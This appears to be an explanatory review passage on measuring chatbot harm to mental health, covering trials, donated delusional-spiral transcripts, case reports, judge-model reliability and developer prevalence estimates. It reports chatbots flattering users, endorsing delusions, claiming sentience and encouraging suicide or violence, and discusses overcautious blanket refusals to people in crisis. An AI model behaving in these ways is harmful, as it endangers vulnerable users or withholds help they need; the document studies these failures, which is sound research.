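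A trial that adds protection is easier to justify. Suppose a company has built a feature that detects when a user is becoming isolated and suggests contacting a friend, but nobody knows whether it works. The company could give it to a random half of consenting adults in January and to the rest in July, with the usual crisis safeguards for everyone throughout. An independent board could stop the trial if the feature did harm, for instance by making people feel watched or rejected.

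The size of such a trial depends on the outcome it measures. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.10 SD change in loneliness. If one user in 1,000 had a serious crisis during the six months and the feature halved that rate, detecting the difference would take about 47,000 people in each group. Few universities could recruit that many, but they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

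Researchers could also withdraw one feature at a time. Turning off memory for a random half of volunteers for a month would test its effect without cutting anyone off from the chatbot. A complete break like the one in Zhao's trial is reasonable for people who mostly want help with work, but it would be riskier for someone who talks to a chatbot every night because nobody else is awake.

Where random assignment isn't acceptable, researchers can survey consenting users every month and link the answers to their chat records. Such a study could include people already receiving psychiatric care, whose clinicians could step in if they got worse. It would show whether a person's messages changed before or after their symptoms did, though a third factor could still have caused both changes. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known comes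 from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress could fund longer-term research.

Changing models complicate longer trials. None of the four main multi-week trials lasted more than four weeks. Ibrahim's trial ran in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A year-long trial of ChatGPT that began in May 2026 would already have outlasted GPT-5.5 Instant.

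Researchers can avoid model updates during a year-long study by running the same copy of an open model throughout, but by the end it may behave unlike anything most people use. Alternatively, they can randomise a feature, such as memory or break reminders, and let both groups receive every model update. The groups then remain comparable, and the result is an average over all the models in use that year. If the feature helped with the first model and did harm with the second, that average could be close to zero, so the researchers would also need to record which model each person was using and when.

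## Donated transcripts and reports of harm

Some people who went through a delusional spiral have donated their chats to researchers. Others have filled in a form about what happened to them or a relative, and psychiatrists have described patients. These sources are the most direct evidence of what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm, but nearly all of this evidence comes from cases selected because something went wrong.

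### 391,562 messages from 19 people

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues looked for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised it on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. They also obtained chat logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

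The researchers excluded eight logs in other languages, files that were hard to read, and logs with no sign of delusions. That left 19 people and 4,761 conversations. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others believed they had invented faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious being.

One person supplied 31% of the messages in the collection and two people supplied nearly half, while five people gave a single conversation each. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages but the median is 14, which means that much of what happened to these people was spread over many separate sessions.

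The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for things that users or chatbots did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, together with the three before it, and rated how well each label fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. A label counted if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for harm and a few other subjects. By this measure, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In about 37% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21% the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient.

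Some of these rates are probably too high. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each tested for one label, Gemini applied the label to 49 messages and a majority of three human raters applied it to 25. Across the whole check, humans confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini had labelled as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had labelled as grand significance.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

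Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The table shows how often the chatbot gave each kind of response, and one case can count in several rows.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
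| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouraging violence, but its chart and the researchers' later summary give 33.3%.)

In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

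The figure of one-third is less certain than that example. It represents about 28 cases, and the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not all of the chatbots' replies. When human raters examined ten replies that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, they agreed with three of the labels. If the same error rate applied here, the chatbot would have encouraged violence in about 10% of cases instead of 33%. The labels may be more accurate directly after a violent message, where a reply is more likely to be about real violence. Only two of the 19 people sent more than four violent messages, so a few people's conversations could also strongly affect the percentages.

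### Romance and longer conversations

The researchers also looked for behaviours associated with longer conversations. For each message, they counted how many followed, adjusting for the message's relative position in the conversation. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, more than twice as many messages followed as when neither did. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, over 50% more followed than when it didn't.

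The calculation shows that romantic messages are typical of long conversations, but it can't show whether romance keeps people talking. At any given fraction of the way through a conversation, the number of messages left depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 left, and one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. Romance may prolong a conversation, or a long conversation may give romance time to develop. The people who fall in love with a chatbot may also be people who write at length anyway.

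A better comparison would take all conversations that reached message 50 and check whether those that included romance by then went on longer. Comparing conversations by the same person would remove differences between people.

### Who influences whom

Dohnány and colleagues found a feedback loop between two language models, one of them playing a paranoid user. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues looked for such a loop in the logs of the 19 real users. They labeled each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did.

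In their model, each delusional message gives a push towards more of them. The push fades by a fixed proportion with every later turn, and pushes from several messages add up. For the user's next message, the model is:

log-odds of a delusional message = a + b × (what is left of the chatbot's pushes) + c × (what is left of the user's own pushes)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The number a is the user's tendency to write delusional messages without either influence, and b and c are the strengths of the two influences. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next reply.

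The next table applies the published estimates to a typical participant. It shows how one delusional message changes the chance that the affected speaker's next message is delusional. The half-life is the number of that speaker's turns it takes for the effect to fall by half.

| Influence | Chance without a push | Chance right after one delusional message | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 7% | 21% | 0.5 turns |
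| Chatbot on user | 5% | 8% | 0.8 turns |
| Chatbot on itself | 7% | 17% | 2.5 turns |
| User on themselves | 5% | 10% | 2.4 turns |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it exceeded the users' effect after about two turns. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest, because its delusional replies often came close together and their effects accumulated. For about a quarter of its replies, its earlier messages had multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. If this is right, a chatbot's ability to recover after endorsing a delusion matters a great deal. Replay tests such as DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues built from these transcripts, measure part of that ability.

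Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it matched the data much worse. Adding the chatbot's messages to the user's own earlier ones therefore improves predictions of the user's next message. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages cause the user's. Suppose a man's ideas become stranger because he sleeps less every night. The chatbot picks up each new idea at once, so its replies help predict what he writes next, even if he would have written it anyway.

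Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. The labelling model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. When it misses one, the chatbot's reply may still reveal the delusion, so in the statistical model the reply appears to predict the user's next message. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages each time, so a delusional reply could lead it to label a user's ambiguous answer as delusional.

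The chatbot's estimated influence on itself may also come partly from the user. One participant pasted the same ritual message into many conversations to bring back the chatbot's persona, and a message like that can shape every later reply. But the model assumes that the user's influence on the chatbot always fades at the same rate, and the estimated rate is fast, so much of the message's lasting effect would show up as the influence of the chatbot's own replies. The model also resets all influence to zero when a new conversation starts, so it can't measure what memory or the user carries from one session to the next.

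### 185 accounts of harm

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed written accounts instead of transcripts. The Human Line Project had collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and accounts with too little detail, the researchers kept 95 accounts from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of clinicians coded each account.

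Of the 185 accounts, 102 described delusions. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Only three of the 185 accounts clearly described a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs. Four relatives or others close to the person reported a death by suicide. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of accounts. Among accounts that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months.

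| Coded as present | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Job loss | 14% | 20% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

The columns differ partly because the form for second-hand accounts asked directly about isolation but not about earlier diagnoses. A mother who has never seen the chats also can't report what the chatbot wrote. Averages over both columns, such as the 32% with an earlier diagnosis, therefore mean little. Hospital admission is harder to overlook, and the two groups reported it about equally often.

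In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the form opened in August, when events from that spring and summer were recent.

Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signals and say they estimate neither prevalence nor cause. The accounts also don't independently confirm the transcript studies, because the Human Line Project helped supply both and some of the same people may appear in each.

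### What a medical history adds

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, whose brother had died three years earlier. She came to believe that he had left a digital version of himself for her to find. GPT-4o told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It reassured her that she wasn't crazy, and she was in a psychiatric hospital hours later.

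Factors other than the chatbot may have contributed to her psychosis, and someone who read only the chat log might miss them. According to her medical history, she had depression and anxiety and took a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She started using the chatbot after 36 hours with little sleep, then spent another sleepless night using it. Lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis. She had never been psychotic before, and her delusions resolved after a week of treatment.

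Her psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months after the first episode, following more lost sleep, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate and which largely didn't encourage the delusions. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped the first delusions to form. The second episode shows that she could become delusional with much less help from it, but because one psychotic episode may make another more likely, we can't infer what would have happened the first time with a more cautious chatbot.

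Heavy chatbot use can also be an early symptom of mental illness. Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the case report, told his university, UCSF (2026), about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, although the showers don't cause the mania.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the additional factor was drug use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, so her doctors investigated her physical health extensively. A transcript might not mention the drug use in the first case or the symptoms in the second.

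### Why harmful cases need a comparison

In an invented example, a chatbot has 100,000 users, and researchers collect the chats of 100 who were harmed. They find that the chatbot often flattered 80 of them. To judge whether flattery is linked to harm, the researchers would also need to know how often the chatbot flattered the other 99,900 users.

| | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot often flattered the user | 80 | 79,920 |
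| Chatbot rarely flattered the user | 20 | 19,980 |

Studies of donated harmful chats can show how often a chatbot flattered people who came to harm. To tell whether flattered users faced a higher risk, researchers also need to know how often it flattered people who were unharmed. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, the chatbot often flatters 80,000 and rarely flatters the other 20,000, and 0.1% of each group comes to harm. Flattery appears in 80 of the 100 harmful cases only because the chatbot often flatters 80% of all users. If it had often flattered just 40% of the unharmed users, the same 80 cases would imply that flattered users faced about six times the risk.

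Even a sixfold difference might not mean that flattery was the cause, because a person who is becoming manic may announce more grand ideas and so receive more praise.

Hospital records can supply one kind of comparison group. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, and 17 others with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless use, such as looking up recipes. In the first group, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% in the second.

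That suggests that people may be vulnerable early in the illness. But clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and chatbots appear in the notes only if a clinician writes about them. Everyone in the comparison also had a psychotic disorder, so it can't show whether chatbots make people more likely to develop psychosis. The raters judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18.

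According to PsyPost, a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom a chatbot may have had harmful effects. The count includes only what clinicians wrote down.

### Missing messages and older models

Donated logs are incomplete because people delete chats and donors may withhold the most embarrassing ones. ChatGPT's exports contain hidden messages, such as instructions or context that the user never saw. These can affect a reply, but Moore's team omitted them from its analysis.

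An export also stores a conversation as a tree, because users can edit a message or ask for a new reply, but the researchers kept only one branch. A user who rejected four sensible answers and kept a fifth that agreed with him would look like someone whose chatbot had agreed at once. The discarded branches could show whether the chatbot or the user drove the conversation, so future studies should analyse them too.

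The logs are also limited in which models they cover. Where the researchers knew the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. The logs contain too few GPT-5 chats to compare the two fairly, and none with later models. Any collection of donated transcripts will lag behind current models, because a spiral can take months to develop and the person then has to recover enough to donate.

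### How to get a fairer sample

Ordinary users are willing to donate too. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. The 300 users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) got theirs by using their European right to a copy of their personal data. Such an export can include the time of each message and the model that answered, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). Moore's team has published its labelling tool, so other researchers could apply the same 28 labels to ordinary histories and begin to fill in the second column.

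But donors aren't typical users. In the project behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of the companion app Character.AI who donated their chats with users who didn't. Donors had lower wellbeing and disclosed more to the chatbot, but used it less intensively. Researchers can partly correct for such differences by giving everyone a short survey before they decide whether to donate, then giving more weight to donations from the kinds of people who rarely donate.

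A matched study would compare people who came to harm with users who didn't but who were similar in age, psychiatric history, the model they used and the month they used it. Graders would read chats from before the harm began, without knowing which group each person belonged to. Matching people on their total hours of use would be a mistake, because flattery might harm people by making them chat longer, and the matching would hide that effect.

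Such a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 80% of harmed users and 60% of the others had received a particular kind of reply. That is far fewer than a randomised trial of a rare crisis needs, because the matched study starts with people who have already come to harm. It can't show how common the harm is, because the researchers decide how many harmed and unharmed people to include. Company estimates of prevalence address that question.

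Linking transcripts to health records would add information about sleep loss, drug use and changes in medication that the transcripts leave out. UCSF and Stanford planned to start a study in 2026 comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

Patients would have to agree to let researchers use their chats, and someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to give valid consent. Asking after recovery avoids this problem but leaves out people who never recover or who die. Hospitals could instead ask patients while they are well whether researchers may use their chats if they become ill again. This would cover relapses but miss first episodes, which made up most of the cases at Vanderbilt.

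## Checking the graders and the metrics

Almost every test result so far depends on a grader, a person or a judge model, that decides whether a reply was harmful. Graders make mistakes, and a correct grade can still measure the wrong thing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what they measured and which claims those measurements support.

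### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Suppose a clinician and a judge model read the same 100 replies. Each marks five as harmful, but not the same five.

| | Clinician: harmful | Clinician: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: harmful | 0 | 5 |
| Judge model: harmless | 5 | 90 |

The judge model and the clinician agreed on 90 of 100 replies, yet the model missed every failure the clinician found. Raw agreement was high only because most replies were harmless and both graders usually rated them that way.

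Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two graders who each mark 5% of replies at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). If their actual agreement is 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05. If each grader had marked half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.8.

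Moore and colleagues report that DelusionEval's model judge had 77.9% accuracy against human labels and a kappa of 0.566. These figures imply chance agreement of about 49%, which is possible only if the humans and the model each flagged between roughly 30% and 70% of the messages in the check. The behaviours were therefore common in that sample, and a judge that does well on common behaviours can do badly on rare ones. For example, if 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies will produce about 25 wrong flags for each correct one.

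DelusionEval's judge must be better than that on at least one behaviour, because it flagged none of GPT-5.4 mini's replies for facilitating harm. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each behaviour, chosen so that as many flags as possible would be correct. A strict cut-off misses more cases, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a few harmful replies. The cut-offs also came from the team's earlier study of the transcripts, which used Gemini 3 Flash for labelling. DelusionEval uses GPT-5.1, and the same cut-offs may not suit its scores.

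### Human graders disagree too

Researchers usually check a judge model against human labels, but these can be unreliable too. When Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website and API, the two human graders' ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 across all eight behaviours, where 1 would be perfect. Their agreement on whether a behaviour was present at all varied by behaviour.

| Behaviour | Kappa between the two human graders |
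|---|---|
| Referral to help | 0.73 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 0.48 |
| Escalation | 0.45 |
| Pushback | 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | 0.20 |
| Harmful advice | 0.13 |

A grader can easily spot a hotline number, but has to imagine what a person might do with a piece of advice to decide whether it is harmful. The graders also often gave the same passage different labels, typically with one calling it escalation or harmful advice and the other calling it reinforcing a delusion. These differences matter less when the behaviours are added together, and the correlation for total negative and total positive behaviour was 0.52.

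Each human's ratings correlated better with the judge model's (0.51 and 0.50) than with the other human's, but that doesn't show that the judge was right. If two people measure the same thing with a lot of random error, each person's measurements will correlate better with a steady third set than with the other person's, even if the third set is always too high. The judge's advantage also nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether a behaviour was present.

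Noisy labels can still support a comparison between chatbots. Each condition had 280 replies, so random errors largely cancelled out, and the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. But the labels are too unreliable to establish that a particular reply was harmful advice.

### VERA-MH's judge against clinicians

Bentley and colleagues did a more thorough check for VERA-MH. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of handling suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 by Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows more than two raters. GPT-4o, the judge model, reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating. Adding it as another rater hardly changed overall agreement, so it rated about as consistently as the clinicians did.

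The judges were less reliable on the ratings that matter most. The four models tested as judges caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that most of the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. GPT-4o also gave that rating in 53 (about 6%) of the comparisons where an individual clinician had given a better one. Some of these may be the clinician's error, but this judge might still give a few bad ratings to a chatbot that clinicians considered harmless, which makes it hard to distinguish a good chatbot from an excellent one.

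The clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons. In the most common disagreement, one clinician saw best practice and another saw high potential for harm in the same conversation. GPT-4o, the judge, matched the clinicians best when users were in imminent danger and open about it. The subgroups were small, but if the pattern is real, the judge is weakest with guarded users.

Each judge gave almost the same ratings when it repeated the task, with an alpha of at least 0.92, but repetition would not reveal an error that a judge makes every time.

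The clinicians and the judge models also used the same scoring form, so their agreement shows that a model can apply the form as a clinician would, but not that users do better when a chatbot meets its criteria. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and clinicians trained elsewhere might have agreed less. Belli and colleagues expect the criteria to change, perhaps dramatically, as experts learn more about good practice.

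### Do judges get worse as transcripts lengthen?

A judge model reading a long transcript may have some of the same problems as a chatbot in a long conversation. Geng and colleagues found that reading long texts can change a model's answers, and a judge that has read 300 friendly messages might grade the next one more leniently. The checks by Kirgis and Bentley can't show whether this happens, because Kirgis's conversations stopped at 20 chatbot replies and Bentley's at 20 turns or 4,000 words.

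The closest evidence concerns long replies. In practice rounds, Bentley's clinicians rated less consistently when a chatbot's replies were longer and broader. In the main study, when GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so GPT-4o's familiarity with its own style probably doesn't fully explain the gap. But the chatbots differ in many ways besides reply length.

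The question affects one of the main results on long conversations, the apparent decline in GPT-5.4. DelusionEval's judge reads each reply together with all the messages before it. If the researchers did the same when they added hundreds of earlier messages, the judge's context grew along with GPT-5.4's. Part of the apparent decline could then come from a change in how the judge grades.

Testing this would take fairly little work. Experts could label 300 replies from deep inside long conversations, and a judge could rate each reply three times, seeing the previous 10, 100 and 400 messages. If the judge's accuracy fell as the history grew, testers would know to show it less. But if they cut too much, the judge could miss why a reply is harmful. "Tonight sounds like a good choice" seems harmless if the judge can't see what the user wrote 80 messages earlier about his plans.

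### A model that refuses everything

Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is said to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Many tests count refusals instead.

Suppose a test contains 20 requests for suicide methods and 80 messages that deserve an answer, from people who feel they can't go on, parents worried about a child, and nurses with questions about overdoses. Model A refuses all 100. Model B refuses 19 of the 20 dangerous requests and responds well to 76 of the other 80 messages. A metric that counts only refusals of dangerous requests gives A 100% and B 95%. If the metric counts good responses to all 100 messages, A gets 20% and B gets 95%.

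Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic's post counts a bare refusal to someone in crisis as a failure in its own right. The post recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article in JMIR Mental Health, gives a clinical reason to worry about refusals. Patients whose psychotherapy ends early tend to have worse outcomes, and on crisis lines a lost connection can interrupt someone who is calming down. According to the article, this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. People who drop out of therapy may have been doing worse already.

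DelusionEval partly guards against rewarding refusals, because it has a separate score for discouraging harm. A model that refused everything would do very well in the other four categories but would probably score close to zero in this one. Moore and colleagues also ran a program that detects refusals and found them in 5.4% of all replies, too few to explain most of the differences between models. In the excerpts about validating a user's suicidal feelings, 13.6% of replies were refusals.

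Recognising distress is a different skill from helping. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which summarises a TIME report, the company Scale AI tested 25 models on 718 dialogues written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In about 35% of the dialogues, the model recognised the distress but offered no useful resources, such as a hotline.

Which chatbot counts as safest can depend on whether the metric covers only avoiding harm or also includes clinical helpfulness. In tests described in mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful responses about suicide, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and clinical helpfulness. The result is plausible, though mpathic works for AI developers and so isn't a disinterested source.

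Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, makes several of these points requirements. Researchers should define precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, compare their judge model with human experts, and publish how closely the two agree. The judge should preferably be a different model from those being tested. A claim about a consumer chatbot should rest on tests of that chatbot, not of the API.

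The guidance suggests at least 100 distinct cases for a complex multi-turn test. That is enough to compare chatbots that fail often, but a chatbot that passed all 100 could still have a failure rate of almost 3%. Ryan quotes the November post's warning that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A test of that length would still be far shorter than the conversations in which many users came to harm.

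### Four ways to score a conversation

Even if every reply is graded perfectly, a tester still has to combine the grades into a score for the conversation. In this invented example, a man who has hardly slept for a week believes he is about to solve a famous problem in physics. He sends the same ten messages to two models, and a grader scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 3 (dangerous).

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
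|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In its fifth reply, model A suggests he stop taking his lithium so he can think more clearly. In its sixth, it withdraws the advice and urges him to call his psychiatrist. Model B is careful for seven replies, then tells him three times that his theory will change the world. If a score of 2 or more counts as a failure, the models compare as follows.

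| Way of scoring | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |
| Worst reply | 3 | 2 | B |
| First failure | Reply 5 | Reply 8 | B |
| Recovery after failure | At the next reply | Not by reply 10 | A |

The right metric depends on how the harm would happen. If the man threw away his tablets as soon as he read the fifth reply, the correction came too late, and the worst reply matters most. If the danger is that he becomes more convinced with each endorsement, model B is worse, and the average or the number of failures in a row is more informative. A survival curve needs the time of the first failure.

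VERA-MH scores each aspect of a conversation by the most serious problem found, so one bad reply can decide the rating, whereas DelusionEval averages over replies, so a single terrible answer hardly changes the result. Neither approach is wrong, but a developer's chatbot could score better on one test while getting worse on the other.

Recovery is the hardest of the four to measure because it can be observed only in conversations that have already failed. Model B had just two more replies in which to recover, and it might have corrected itself at reply 12.

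Grading errors also distort some of these measures more than others. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. A chatbot that never fails would get an average failure rate of 2%, close to the true rate of zero. But in a conversation of 100 replies, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%, so the judge would report a first failure in most of that chatbot's conversations.

Missed failures distort measurements of recovery in the opposite direction. If a judge misses one harmful reply in five, and a chatbot writes ten harmful replies in a row, the judge has an 89% chance of labeling at least one of them safe. The chatbot would then seem to have recovered when it hadn't. Testers can reduce both problems by having a person read the reply that the judge marks as the first failure, and by counting a recovery only after several safe replies in a row. Publishing the grade of every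 reply would let others calculate whichever measure they need.

### What a transcript can't show

Even a perfect grader would see only the text. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that text alone isn't enough in mental health, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some who are hard to follow and seem detached from reality may pose no danger to anyone.

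The article therefore proposes measuring the person as well. After a short conversation, researchers would ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They would then find out how participants slept that night and what they did afterwards. For serious harm, it proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their transcripts. Researchers would link these transcripts to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

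The first part of the plan is feasible. Asking a few questions before and after a chat adds minutes to an experiment, and researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots. Measuring sleep requires waiting until the next morning and perhaps using a wearable device. Serious harm is much harder to study because it is rare. If one in 1,000 users had a crisis, linking the records of 10,000 people would yield about ten cases.

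The quick measures also need validation. Someone planning a wedding with a chatbot may be excited, keen to continue and short of sleep even though nothing is wrong. A rise in certainty is worrying if the belief is false, but it can also mean that a nervous student has finally understood a proof. Researchers would have to show that changes over ten minutes predict what happens over months, which would still require a large, long study.

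Privacy is a harder obstacle than cost for linked records. The article recommends collecting as little as possible, storing names separately and restricting access to secure research environments. But Moore and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from long conversations, which matter most here. The hospital could instead run the judge model inside its own system and release only the scores. Outsiders couldn't then check the labels against the text, so an independent team would need access to a sample.

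The proposal is still worth the trouble because the tests described so far lack evidence that their scores predict harm. None of the studies behind them followed users to see whether those with a better-scoring chatbot came to less harm. Moore and colleagues warn against treating a good DelusionEval result as proof of clinical safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says more broadly in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure of learning much about untested settings from the results.

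There is some evidence for weaker connections than one between test scores and people's health. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that did better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use. This connects a score to a model's behaviour, but not to anyone's health. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, however, worse self-harm scores in tests didn't come with more undesirable replies in live trials. The randomised trials of flattering chatbots connect flattery, which many tests measure, to people's attitudes and satisfaction, but not to crises.

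To check directly whether a test predicts how users fare, a company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two chatbot versions that score clearly differently on it, both safe enough to release. It could then track the users' sleep, beliefs and use of crisis services. If users of the better-scoring version did no better, developers would have reason to doubt the test.

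## What developers measure and how they decide

Donated chats and test accounts show what a chatbot wrote to particular people. Only the company that runs the chatbot can count how many others had a similar conversation. Its records cover whole conversations, each account's history and the model version that wrote each reply, until the company deletes them.

With such records, a company could draw a survival curve from real conversations instead of simulated ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published less detailed estimates of how many users or conversations show signs of trouble.

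### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column converts each share into a number of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
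|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can be counted in more than one row. At a billion weekly users, the same shares would come to 700,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could shift substantially as its methods and users changed, so the shares may have changed since October 2025.

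The 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week could be the same people every week or different people each time, so the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%. A small group with lasting problems would need a chatbot that recognises risk across sessions, while a large group who each have one bad week would depend more on how it handles a single conversation. OpenAI could use its account histories to find out which case is closer to the truth.

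These are base rates for distress, and they don't show how often the chatbot responds badly to people in distress. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning got a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week, and at 10% it would be 120,000. OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its policies became about 65% less common in conversations about self-harm and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance, but it gave no starting rate for live traffic. The company also introduced both a new model and additional safeguards during the period the self-harm figure covers, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

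For long conversations, OpenAI built a set of difficult cases from real-world scenarios and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. In the text of its post, OpenAI doesn't specify how long the conversations were, or whether the percentage counts replies or whole conversations. Up to one in 20 of these hard cases went wrong if it counts conversations, but the share of conversations with a failure could be much higher if it counts replies. The later figure of roughly 99% comes from a different test, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the models improved.

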